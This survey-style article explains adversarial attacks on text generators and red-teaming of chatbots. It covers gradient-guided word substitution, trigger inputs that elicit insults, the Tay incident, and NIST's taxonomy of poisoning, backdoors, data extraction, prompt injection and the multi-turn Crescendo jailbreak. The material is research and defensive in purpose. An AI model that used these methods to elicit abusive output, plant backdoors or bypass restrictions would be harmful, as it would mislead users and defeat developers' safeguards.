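# Adversarial attacks on text generators and the safety testing of dialogue systems

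## How text generators work and what it means to attack one

A text generator is a model that produces text word by word from an input, as in translation, summarisation or dialogue. An adversarial attack on a text generator is an attempt to make it fail by choosing its input. Output-quality attacks make the output wrong, irrelevant, unusable or needlessly long. Harm-eliciting attacks succeed when the output contains something the system should never produce in that setting, such as racial abuse from a customer-service chatbot. A dialogue system is a text generator, together with any filters and instructions around it, that replies to a person over one or more turns. Developers of dialogue systems attack their own products to measure and reduce these failures, which is called adversarial testing or red teaming.

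### From an input to a text

A text generator builds its output from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. For most purposes, one can think of tokens as words.

At each step, the model uses the input and the words written so far to compute a score for every entry in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score, which makes every value positive, and dividing the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The model then adds one word to the end of the text and repeats the computation. The vocabulary includes an end marker, and the text stops when the model produces it.

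The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each one conditional on the input and on everything before it. For an input x and a three-word output,

P(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

Suppose that somebody asks a chatbot how a film was, and that every reply has exactly three words. (The figures here are invented.) The model gives "it" a probability of 0.55 as the first word and "very" 0.45. After "it", the likeliest word is "was" at 0.6, and after "it was" the likeliest is "long" at 0.5. After "very" comes "funny" at 0.9, and after "very funny" comes "indeed", also at 0.9. So:

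P("it was long") = 0.55 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.165

P("very funny indeed") = 0.45 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.3645

What the chatbot writes also depends on its decoding rule, the procedure that picks words from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at every step, so it writes "it was long" every time, although the other reply is more than twice as likely. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write that the main drawback of greedy decoding is that it can miss a probable word that follows a less probable one. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial texts at once.

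Sampling draws each word at random, in proportion to its probability. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line one unit long, divided into pieces whose lengths are the words' probabilities. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) points out that drawing word by word this way is mathematically the same as drawing a complete text from the model's distribution. The chatbot would therefore answer "very funny indeed" about 36 times in a hundred and "it was long" 16 or 17 times.

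Both extremes work badly for longer and freer texts. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released that year. When they searched for highly probable continuations, the model fell into loops, partly because each repetition of a phrase made the next more probable. Plain sampling gave incoherent text, which they traced to the tens of thousands of unlikely words whose small probabilities add up. If such words make up 3% of the probability at each step (Aboulalaâ's figure), a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. Holtzman and colleagues proposed sampling only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities reach a chosen total. Other common remedies keep a fixed number of top candidates or sharpen the distribution with a setting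 called temperature.

The effect of an attack depends on the decoding rule. Suppose a small change to the question about the film moves the first-word probabilities from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.49 and 0.51 and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. Under greedy decoding, the whole reply changes to "very funny indeed". Under sampling, the distribution of replies barely changes, and the share of "it was long" drops from 16.5% to 14.7%. On a system that samples, the same input can also cause a failure on one attempt and none on the next.

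This procedure does not check whether the text is true or decent. A high probability means the text is typical of the language the model learned from. Aboulalaâ stresses that no term in the basic training objective refers to the world outside the text.

### Adversarial inputs, from pictures to words

The idea of an adversarial input took its present form in image classification. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a neural network labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label they had chosen. For a picture x, a classifier f and a chosen label l, this is the smallest r such that f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value still in its permitted range. The changes were barely visible. One network labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065, where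 pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to pictures of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. It got none of the adversarial pictures right, though they looked almost unchanged.

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a way to produce such pictures in a single step:

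x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J measures how wrong the model's answer is, given its weights θ and the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓ J shows which direction of change in each pixel makes the answer worse, and the attacker moves every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in that direction. Their explanation is that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, these changes add up to a shift of εmn in the output, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known illustration, in which the model labels a picture of a panda "gibbon".

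Xu and colleagues define adversarial examples broadly, as inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. Either a person or an algorithm can choose these adversarial inputs. A perturbation is a change to an existing input, usually meant to keep its meaning. A trigger input causes a specified output and need not resemble anything a normal user would write.

The image method does not transfer directly to text, because words are discrete. An attacker can make a pixel 0.007 brighter but cannot move "film" 0.007 of the way towards "book". *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) points out that there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences, and that an attacker cannot simply compute a gradient with respect to a word. The argument about many invisible changes also fails, because even the smallest edit to a sentence is visible to a reader. Attackers must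 instead search by swapping, inserting or deleting whole words or characters.

A one-word change can also alter the meaning. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) warn in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* that even a human reader may no longer give the original answer after such an edit. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, use the sentence "policeman helps protesters to keep the assembly in order" for translation into German. If an attacker replaces "helps" with "arrests" and the German describes an arrest, the translator has worked correctly. The attack succeeds only if the English still contains "helps" and the German describes the policeman arresting the protesters.

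A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels and fails if it picks the wrong one. A generator with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁹⁴ different texts of twenty tokens. If any change to the original output counted as a failure, an attacker could claim success for turning "the" into "a". For this reason, Cheng and colleagues left attacks judged this way out of their experiments and looked for stricter definitions of success.

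Translation ties the output closely to the input, but *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) observes that in dialogue the input constrains a plausible output only loosely. Many replies to one message are acceptable, and they may have no words in common.

*Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of how small changes to an input affect a dialogue model's replies. It used two models, one trained on Reddit discussions of films and the other on discussions of politics. For each model, the researchers took 20 sentences, made 1,000 versions of each with a single character changed and six paraphrases, and compared the replies with the reply to the original. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the film sentences with a changed character averaged 0.93 against the original sentences, but the replies to them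 averaged only 0.67 against the original replies. For politics, the figures were 0.94 and 0.75. One input was a remark that the film *Inside Out* was really funny, and the model replied that it was hilarious. When one letter was missing from "Inside", the model replied that the film had not been funny.

Either of those replies would be normal from a person who had seen the film, so it is hard to say which one is the failure. The fault shows only when someone compares them. A similarity score cannot distinguish a bad reply from one that is different but equally good. The models in this test also retrieved existing replies instead of writing new ones word by word, so the result is evidence about dialogue systems of that time more than about text generation in general.

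### What the attacker knows and wants

With white-box access, an attacker can use the model's weights and gradients. In the film example, they could read the probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 and work out which edits narrow the gap. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the replies. Under greedy decoding, every reply is "it was long" until an edit makes the other option more probable, so the attacker can't tell when they are close. Xu and colleagues considered black-box attacks more practical because most developers keep their models' parameters private. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can have white-box access.

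An adversarial input made for one model may also work on another, so an attacker who cannot see inside the target can prepare inputs on a different model and try them on the target. The success rate can depend heavily on the pair of models. Across six small digit classifiers, Szegedy and colleagues found that between 2% and 87% of the pictures made for one classifier also fooled another.

Attacks can be untargeted or targeted. In an untargeted attack, the attacker seeks any failure, which for a classifier means f(x′) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker seeks a specified output, f(x′) = y′. Zhang and colleagues note that the two coincide when there are only two labels, since the only wrong answer is also the only possible target. They differ greatly for a text generator. To get a particular sentence by sampling, an attacker has to make every word in it likely, because the sentence's probability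 is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Ten words at 0.9 each produce the complete sentence only about 35% of the time, and a single word at 0.01 limits it to at most 1%. Attacks meant to elicit harmful text can be of either kind, since one attacker may want an exact sentence while another will accept anything abusive.

### The parts of a deployed dialogue system

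The model is only one part of a chatbot. The developer usually writes instructions that come before the conversation and set the system's role, its tone and what it should decline to do. The conversation history holds the earlier messages and replies. Filters may check the user's message before it reaches the model, the reply before it reaches the user, or both.

In the product formula, x then stands for the instructions, the history and the newest message, joined into one sequence. This complicates safety because the developer's instructions affect the output in the same way as the user's words, by shifting the probabilities of the next word, and don't guarantee that the model will comply. Wang and colleagues list instructions among the standard ways to control a generator, but add that minor changes in wording can greatly affect how well it performs. The system's replies also become part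 of the input on later turns, so an attacker who writes only the user's messages still has some influence over the rest of the history.

An attack on the whole system has to get past the filters as well as the model. A model may produce harmful text when tested alone, but the system around it may block that text. An attacker may also have white-box access to a published model but only black-box access to the filters a company has put around it. A test result is hard to interpret unless the testers state which parts of the system were switched on.

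### Why chatbot builders took up the subject

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds, on Twitter. Tay soon posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust. Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours, according to the BBC's report *Tay*, or in less than 16 hours, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft's Peter Lee apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users who exploited a vulnerability. He also said Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay before release.

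Microsoft did not disclose what the vulnerability was. *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (The Hacker News, 2016) reported that users got some of the tweets by asking Tay to repeat their words, while Tay produced other offensive replies itself. Henderson and colleagues attributed the slurs to the content Tay had learned from. These explanations call for different fixes. A filter on the output might catch a repeated slur, but a system that learns from hostile users also needs protection for its training data. Tay may well have suffered both kinds of attack that Xu and colleagues distinguish: poisoning, which corrupts the training data, and attacks on a fixed model through its input.

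In 2017, Henderson and colleagues generalised from the episode, warning that a dialogue system that is safe under normal conditions may still produce harmful output when somebody chooses the input to cause it. They defined safe behaviour as having no offensive or harmful effects on the people in the conversation, and added that the definition may change with the application. They also showed that the danger went beyond insults to leaked secrets. They added ten pairs of secret phrases to 10,000 pairs of ordinary technical-support dialogue and trained a small model on the mixture. When given the first phrase of a secret pair, the model produced the second almost every time. Secrets made from words already common in the dialogues were harder to extract.

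Henderson and colleagues thought an absolute guarantee of safety was probably unachievable, so they suggested a conditional one. They proposed training a second model to recognise unsafe replies, then setting an upper limit on how often the dialogue system produces replies the second model would flag. The value of this limit depends on how accurate the second model is. When they ran an existing detector of hate speech and offensive language over the technical-support dialogues, it flagged "killing a process", the ordinary phrase for stopping a computer program.

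## The parts of an attack and the kinds of attack they produce

Most published attacks on text models change individual words or characters in an existing input. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) surveys these attacks and concludes that each is "simply a distinct configuration of four components". The goal function defines what counts as a successful attack. The transformations are the changes the attacker may make to the input. The constraints determine which altered inputs are valid, and the search method sets the order in which the attacker tries the changes. The scheme comes from *TextAttack* (2020), a software library by Morris, Lifland and colleagues that assembles attacks from these components.

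Earlier surveys grouped attacks by features such as the attacker's access to the model or the size of the edits. Roth and colleagues objected that many attacks differ in only one component, so a trivial change can move an attack into another group.

### The four components

*Seq2Sick*, the attack on translation and summarisation models by Cheng and colleagues, is easy to divide into four components. In one version, the goal is an output that contains every word on a list the attacker chooses. The attacker may replace any word of the input with any other word in the model's vocabulary. The constraint is a penalty on each altered word, which keeps most of the sentence unchanged. The search follows the model's gradient. The other version changes only the goal, which is an output that differs from the original at every position.

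Attacks on generators have no standard goal, unlike attacks on classifiers. *TextAttack* offers several, including an output that has no overlap with the original and an output with a low BLEU score. BLEU measures how many word sequences a text shares with a reference text. Roth and colleagues found other goals in the literature, such as changing one chosen word of the output or finding an incorrect input that produces a specified output.

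The permitted changes range from a character to a phrase. For a review that calls a movie "absolutely fantastic", Roth and colleagues give the examples of replacing "fantastic" with "f4ntastic" and "movie" with "film" or "cinematic experience". An attacker can take replacement words from a thesaurus, from a language model that fills in a blank, or from a model's embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings, even if their meanings differ. "East" and "west" can have similar embeddings, so an attacker who chooses a replacement this way may reverse the meaning of the sentence.

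Constraints are meant to filter out such replacements. An attacker might require that the new word be the same part of speech, that the sentence pass a grammar checker, or that the number of edits stay below a limit. The choice of constraint can determine whether an attack counts as a success. Roth and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants "22C" to appear in the German translation of "Save me it's over 100F". Changing "100F" to "102F" in the English achieves this. The attack is valid if the sentence only has to avoid looking suspicious, but not if it has to keep its meaning.

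Looser constraints make it easier to do damage. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, attacked a French–English translator by replacing words. The attack cut the quality score of the translations by about 26% when any word could replace any other, and by about 15% when only a word's ten nearest neighbours could replace it. Roth and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the success rates of attacks under different constraints.

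The scheme needs some adjustment for trigger inputs. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), a benchmark of search algorithms, defines the search space as all the altered versions of an original input that the constraints allow. He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, had no original input to alter when they looked for inputs that would make dialogue models produce insults and threats. They began with a random sequence of words and allowed any replacement at any position. In a stricter version, they also required a language model to rate the input about as likely as an ordinary sentence from the same dialogues. Constraints usually measure how close an input is to something a user wrote, but this one measures whether a user might plausibly write it.

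Attacks in which one model learns to write inputs for another fit Roth and colleagues' framework less well. In an earlier version of their survey, they called the framework "broadly applicable to other attack classes", but in the later version they wrote that applying it to such attacks is "not straightforward".

### Searching with gradients

Even tight constraints leave too many possible inputs to try them all. If each word in a twelve-word sentence can be kept or swapped for one of ten acceptable replacements, the sentence has 11¹² versions, or about three trillion. Researchers therefore limit how many versions an attack may run through the model. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) set the limit at 200 runs when the attack supplied training examples and 2,000 when it served as a test. An attack that reaches its limit without succeeding counts as a failure, although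 a longer search might have succeeded.

An attacker can make the problem smaller by changing one word at a time, trying every replacement at every position, keeping the best one and starting again. With twelve words and a vocabulary of 40,000, each round still takes 480,000 runs of the model. With white-box access, the attacker can guess which replacements are promising with much less computation.

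Let L be the loss, a number that the attacker wants to raise. In an untargeted attack, it might measure how improbable the model finds its original reply. The gradient ∇L, taken with respect to the embedding of one input word, shows how quickly the loss changes as each number in that embedding changes. If the attacker replaces the old word with a new one, calculus gives a first-order approximation of the result:

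L(new) ≈ L(old) + (new embedding − old embedding) · ∇L

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Since L(old) is the same for every candidate, the attacker can rank the candidates by

score = (new embedding − old embedding) · ∇L

Michel and colleagues used this rule against translation models. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, reversed the sign because they wanted to lower the loss on an output they had chosen. Both built on HotFlip, an earlier attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the model, and the attacker can then score the whole vocabulary with simple multiplications. For every model Wallace and colleagues considered, this scoring took less computation than running the model once.

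Suppose that somebody asks a chatbot "How was the film?" and an attacker wants to replace "film". Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but here they have two, and all the figures are invented. "Film" is at (1, 1), the loss is 3, and the gradient is (2, −1). The loss therefore rises when the first number goes up or the second goes down. "Movie" is at (1.2, 0.9), which differs from "film" by (0.2, −0.1), so its score is

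0.2 × 2 + (−0.1) × (−1) = 0.5

The rule predicts that "movie" will raise the loss from 3 to 3.5. To compare predictions with results, suppose also that the true loss is 3 + 2a − b − 1.5a², where (a, b) is the difference from "film".

| Replacement | Embedding | Score | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cinema | (0.8, 1.3) | −0.7 | 2.3 | 2.24 |
| movie | (1.2, 0.9) | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.44 |
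| picture | (1.6, 0.7) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.96 |
| reel | (3, 0) | 5 | 8 | 2 |

"Reel" has by far the highest score but gives the worst result. The attacker wants to make the original reply less likely. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that reply's probability, the probability starts at about 5%. "Picture" lowers it to 2%, but "reel" raises it to 14%.

The gradient is only the slope at the starting point, so it misses the term −1.5a², which hardly matters for a nearby word such as "movie" but outweighs everything else for a distant one. Michel and colleagues consider only the ten nearest neighbours, which makes the approximation more accurate and the replacements more likely to have related meanings. The rule also assumes that the rest of the input stays fixed, but replacing one word changes the gradients for the others.

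For these reasons, attackers use the rule to shortlist candidates, then run each one through the model. At each position, He and Glass kept the 100 most promising words, about 1% of the vocabulary, and measured the true loss for each. They made up to 50 passes through the input, one position at a time, and stopped when a full pass brought no improvement. They ranked words by (new embedding) · ∇L, without subtracting the old embedding. This gives the same order at a single position, because the subtraction would change every score there by the same amount. The subtraction matters only when an attacker compares replacements at different positions.

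Changing one word at a time can miss a pair of changes that works only in combination. To reduce this risk, He and Glass repeated the search from ten random starting points and kept the best result, while Wallace and colleagues used beam search. Wallace and colleagues also averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs to find one short sequence of words that would work in front of any of them.

### Why rounding to the nearest word fails

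Attacks on images can follow the gradient directly. An attacker can try the same with text by treating the embeddings as ordinary numbers, adjusting them freely until the model gives the desired output, and then replacing each adjusted embedding with the nearest real word.

In the film example, suppose that free adjustment moves "film" from (1, 1) to (1.67, −2), where the loss is about 6.7, more than double its starting value. No word has that embedding, so the attacker rounds to the nearest word, "reel", which is 2.4 away. The loss for "reel" is only 2, so the rounded input is worse for the attacker than the original sentence.

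Cheng and colleagues tried this method on 100 inputs from Gigaword, a summarisation dataset, with chosen keywords as the target, and it failed on all of them. They explained that the adjusted embeddings matched no real word, and that in a space with many dimensions even the nearest word can be far away. Their own method returns to real words after every step and adds a penalty for moving too far from them. Wallace and colleagues also tried a method that returns to real words in this way, but found that the substitution rule reached a result faster.

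He and Glass trained a dialogue model on technical-support conversations and searched for inputs that would produce 1,000 malicious replies they had written and, as a control, 500 normal replies the model had already produced. They represented each input word as a list with one entry per vocabulary word. A real word's list has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. When the entries could take other values, the search found inputs for 1.7% of the malicious replies and 63.4% of the normal ones. After they rounded the lists to real words, both figures fell to 0%.

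The model had produced every one of the normal replies in response to a real input, so a working input existed for each, yet the method found none. If He and Glass had tested only the malicious replies, readers might have taken the 0% as evidence that the model was safe. A failed search is weak evidence of safety unless the same search can find failures that are known to exist.

### Searching without gradients

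With black-box access, an attacker can train a proxy, a model that imitates the target, and use its gradients. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can also delete one word at a time and rank the words by how much each deletion matters. Roth and colleagues cite a benchmark in which this ranking worked about as well as ranking by gradient, though it takes many more runs.

Paraphrasing rewords a whole sentence at once. The attacker generates many rewordings, submits them, and keeps the one whose reply comes closest to the goal. This produces inputs that single-word changes can't easily produce, such as "grin and bear it" in place of "bite the bullet". Roth and colleagues give that example and list paraphrase models as a direction for future attacks. The attack relies largely on the paraphrase model to preserve the original meaning, so if the model's rewordings drift from that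 meaning, the attack does too.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned high rewards. One attack in Roth and colleagues' survey used this method to learn which synonyms to swap. Against a dialogue system, the program can write complete messages, and the reward can be a classifier's estimate of how harmful the system's reply was. Training such a program takes a lot of computation, but afterwards it can produce new inputs without a new search for each one.

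A second language model can also do the searching. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a set-up with three models. An attacker model writes an input, the target model replies, and a judge model scores the reply. The attacker model can then revise its input without human help. The set-up needs only query access to each model.

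In this set-up the judge is the goal function. If it misclassifies a harmless reply as harmful, the search counts the reply as a success and may then look for similar ones. The attacker model combines two components that Roth and colleagues keep separate, because it both determines which changes are possible and selects which to try next. Instructions may be the only limits on what it writes, or there may be no limits at all.

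### What the attacker wants

The four components describe how an attack works. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on generative systems mainly by what the attacker wants, and define four goals:

- **Availability breakdown:** the attacker disrupts other people's ability to get timely and consistent access to the system's outputs or functions.
- **Integrity violation:** the attacker makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce output that serves the attacker's aims.
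- **Privacy compromise:** the attacker gains unauthorised access to restricted information, such as training data, model weights or documents the system can read.
- **Misuse enablement:** the attacker deliberately gets round technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use.

Vassilev and colleagues apply three standard categories from computer security (availability, integrity and privacy) to attacks on classifiers, and add a fourth, misuse, for generative systems. A chatbot's owner has to worry about what it might write for a user, which is rarely a concern with a spam filter.

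Output-quality and harm-eliciting attacks can each serve more than one of these goals. An output-quality attack violates integrity if it produces a wrong translation, and threatens availability if it makes the output so long that other users have to wait. A harm-eliciting attack can fall under misuse or integrity, depending on whether the owner had tried to prevent the output. Some privacy attacks are neither kind, because a leaked document may be accurate, well written and inoffensive.

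Poisoning happens during training. The attacker either adds or alters training examples (data poisoning) or changes the model itself (model poisoning), for example by publishing a corrupted model that other developers build on. Either method can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular word or phrase. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack on instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, in which a chosen phrase made the model produce wrong summaries or unusable text. They also cite evidence that backdoors can survive later safety training. The trigger inputs that He and Glass looked for instead exploit weaknesses left by ordinary training.

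Data extraction recovers information that a system holds but should not reveal. This may be the developer's instructions, a document the system is using to answer a question, or text the model memorised during training, like the secret phrases in Henderson and colleagues' experiment. In an attack on GPT-2, researchers prompted the model with many openings and then tested which continuations came from its training data. They needed the test because a model can also invent convincing details, such as a telephone number. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker who already knows more can usually extract more.

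Prompt injection is possible because a model receives the developer's instructions and less trusted text in one sequence. An attacker writes text that the model follows as an instruction, overriding what the developer wrote. In direct injection, the attacker is the user. In indirect injection, a third party puts the text in a web page, email or document that the system will later read. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under all four goals because it can serve any of them. They use "jailbreak" more narrowly, for a user's attempt to get around restrictions on the output.

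### Access, timing, source and number of turns

White-box and black-box access are the ends of a range. Of two services that hide their weights, one may still return word probabilities or let users change the temperature. Vassilev and colleagues add that attackers differ in what they can alter. Some can only send messages, while others control part of the training data, a document the system will read, or the model itself. An attacker who can retrain a model may be able to remove its refusals, and then needs no adversarial input.

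The timing of an attack affects who can find it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a response during training, and somebody has to supply the phrase that activates it during use. Developers who test only the finished system may miss the backdoor because they would have to guess the phrase.

When an attack comes through third-party text, the user is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that summarizes a web page falsely because an attacker placed text there. A filter that checks only the user's message would miss this attack.

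The number of turns changes what the attacker has to search for, although it is not one of the dimensions of the NIST taxonomy. In a single-turn attack, the attacker looks for one input, whereas over several turns the attacker can adapt each message to the system's last reply. Vassilev and colleagues describe Crescendo, an attack in which a series of apparently harmless messages eventually leads to output the system should have refused. A filter that checks each message separately may block none of them.

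The table below applies these distinctions to eight published attacks. One of them, *Bad Characters* (Boucher and colleagues, 2022, as described by Roth and colleagues), uses invisible or deceptive characters. One version of it is designed to make the model take as long as possible to process the input.

| Attack | Result the attacker wants | Goal | Access | Timing | Source of the text | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
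| *Seq2Sick* | Wrong translation or summary | Integrity | White-box | Use | User | One |
| He and Glass's search | Chosen insult or threat | Integrity | White-box | Use | User | One |
| Universal triggers | Racist text from GPT-2 | Integrity | White-box to find, black-box to reuse | Use | User | One |
| *Bad Characters*, slow-down version | Long processing time | Availability | Black-box | Use | User | One |
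| Extraction from GPT-2 | Memorised training text | Privacy | Black-box, with probabilities | Use | User | One |
| Poisoned instruction tuning | Wrong or unusable text after a chosen phrase | Integrity | Control of some training data | Training, then use | Contributor of training data | One |
| Indirect prompt injection | False summary | Integrity | Black-box, with control of a web page | Use | Third party | One |
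| Crescendo | Output the owner has restricted | Misuse | Black-box | Use | User | Several |

Some entries in the goal column involve judgement, because the category depends on the system as well as the attack. Vassilev and colleagues discuss universal triggers among the techniques for enabling misuse, which is reasonable for a chatbot trained to refuse some requests. GPT-2 had no such training, so Wallace and colleagues had no restriction to bypass. Their attack fits better under integrity, though only loosely, since GPT-2's task was to continue whatever text it received. The same search against a newer chatbot would count as misuse.

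### When a chatbot insults a user

The paper by He and Glass opens with a hypothetical case in which a user asks an AI assistant a question and it replies, "You're so stupid, I don't want to help you." The user neither asked for the insult nor provoked it.

The NIST index lists "misaligned outputs" under integrity. In the taxonomy, this entry covers attacks in which a third party uses indirect prompt injection to make a system untrustworthy. Examples include false summaries, hidden sources and recommendations for fraudulent products. The insult would belong there if somebody had planted text in a web page to make the assistant abuse its users.

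The case He and Glass describe is not misuse, because the user was not trying to get around a restriction. It would be misuse if the user had worked to make a polite assistant abusive, perhaps to post a screenshot. If the owner had never restricted insults, the same effort would be closer to an integrity violation. It would also be an integrity violation if an attacker had poisoned the training data so that a common word in the question triggered the abuse.

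Finally, the system may have produced the insult in response to an ordinary question, without any attack. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that arise from flaws in design or implementation outside adversarial use, so their taxonomy does not cover this case, even though the insult is just as unpleasant for the user.

All of these cases could leave the same question and insult in the chat log. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know what other text the system had read, where its training data came from, what the owner had restricted and what the user intended. Classifying attacks by output requires none of this information, because the insult is harmful in every case. A security team trying to stop an attacker needs to know the cause, while someone measuring how often a chatbot abuses its users can start with the replies.

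Adversarial testing also has to cover failures that happen without an attacker. NIST's glossary defines red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, including unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, which is broader than the list of attacks in the same document. A tester who searches thousands of ordinary questions for one that leads to an insult is choosing inputs to make the system fail, but a customer could type any question the search finds without meaning to cause trouble.

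## Attacks that make the output worse

Automating an attack on output quality requires a numerical measure of quality that a search can optimise. Researchers began with translation and summarisation, where the input largely determines what a good output contains. Dialogue allows many acceptable replies, so they had to look for other signs of failure. The same problem has since arisen with language models that answer questions from documents or reason at length before replying.

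### Replacing the output or adding chosen words

Cheng and colleagues defined two loss functions for attacks on summaries and translations, one for each version of their attack. Both use the model's pre-softmax scores for the vocabulary at each position. They designed each version to minimize its loss.

The first loss is meant to replace the whole output. For each position, it takes the gap

gap = score of the original word − highest score of any other word

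and adds up max(−ε, gap) over all positions. Suppose that the original word scores 5.0 at some position and its closest rival scores 4.2 (the figures are invented). The gap is 0.8. When the rival overtakes the original word, the gap becomes negative and greedy decoding writes the rival instead. The floor of −ε means that the attack gains nothing by pushing further at a position where it already leads by ε.

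Cheng and colleagues describe the goal as an output that shares no words with the original, but they counted an attack as successful if the two outputs differed at every position, which is easier to achieve. In one of their examples, the summary "floods on yangtze river continue" became "flooding in water recedes in river", which still contains "river" but in sixth place instead of fourth. The original summary with one extra word at the front would usually count as a success too.

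The second loss is meant to make chosen keywords appear. Here the gap at each position is the highest score of any other word minus the score of the keyword. The attack uses whichever position has the smallest gap, so a keyword can appear anywhere in the output:

loss = sum over keywords of [ smallest value of max(−ε, gap) at any position ]

To avoid assigning two keywords the same position, the attack places each keyword only in a position that no other keyword already occupies.

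Cheng and colleagues tested the losses on LSTMs. These neural networks were standard for translation before the transformer, the design behind current language models. The summarisation inputs came from three sets of news sentences, with average sentence lengths of 30 to 36 words. The English sentences for translation into German averaged 11.5 words.

| Goal | Success, summaries | Words changed | Success, translations | Words changed |
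|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different word at every position | 84–86% | 2–3 | 89% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | above 99% | 2 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 88–97% | 5–6 | 91% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 37–43% | 9 | 70% | 5.3 |

The attack needs few edits for the first two goals. With three keywords, it fails on most summaries even after changing about nine words. With the same number of keywords in translation, it changes nearly half the sentence. Cheng and colleagues concluded that these models are harder to attack than image classifiers, and believed that the models could not produce some sentences.

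They also checked whether the altered inputs kept their meaning. An online sentiment classifier gave a different result for only 2.2% of 500 altered sentences. But sentiment is a poor proxy for meaning, since a news report can name a different country or event and remain just as negative. The altered sentences were also much less like normal English. On one set of news sentences, the two-keyword attack raised perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, from 102 to 352.

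The keyword attack had mixed results on later models. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023) ran it on transformer translators with "war" as the required word. It succeeded on 87% of sentences from English to French but only 27% from English to German. Their own attack, which uses a separate language model to judge which words are similar, succeeded on 99% and 84%. The low German figure was therefore due more to the weakness of the keyword attack than to the strength of the translator.

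### Keeping the meaning of the input

A changed output is evidence of a fault only if the altered input still means the same as the original. Michel and colleagues therefore proposed that a valid perturbation must preserve the meaning of the source while destroying the meaning of the output.

Their measure of success adds two numbers:

S = source similarity + relative target loss

Source similarity compares the altered input with the original on a scale from 0 to 1. To find the relative target loss, one scores the translation against a human reference translation before and after the attack:

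relative target loss = (old score − new score) / old score

If the score falls from 60 to 45, the loss is 0.25. If the score stays the same or rises, the loss is 0. Dividing by the old score makes results comparable across languages that are easier or harder to translate.

An attack succeeds if S is greater than 1, which means that it has destroyed more of the output's meaning than of the input's. Two changes that expose no fault fail this test. Leaving the sentence unchanged scores 1 + 0 = 1, and replacing it with an unrelated sentence scores about 0 + 1 = 1.

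The result depends on how one measures similarity. Michel and colleagues asked French and English speakers to rate pairs of sentences from 0 to 5, then compared the ratings with three automatic scores. The ratings correlated best with chrF, which counts the character sequences that two texts share. The correlation was 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English, compared with 0.42 and 0.36 for BLEU. The correlations for chrF are moderate, so it can compare attacks on average but may misjudge a single sentence.

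They then made three substitutions in each French sentence and translated the results into English. They compared unrestricted replacements, nearest-neighbour replacements, and swaps of neighbouring letters inside a word, such as "Puorquoi" for "Pourquoi". The table gives the results for an LSTM with a vocabulary of whole words.

| Permitted change | Source similarity | Relative target loss | S |
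|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
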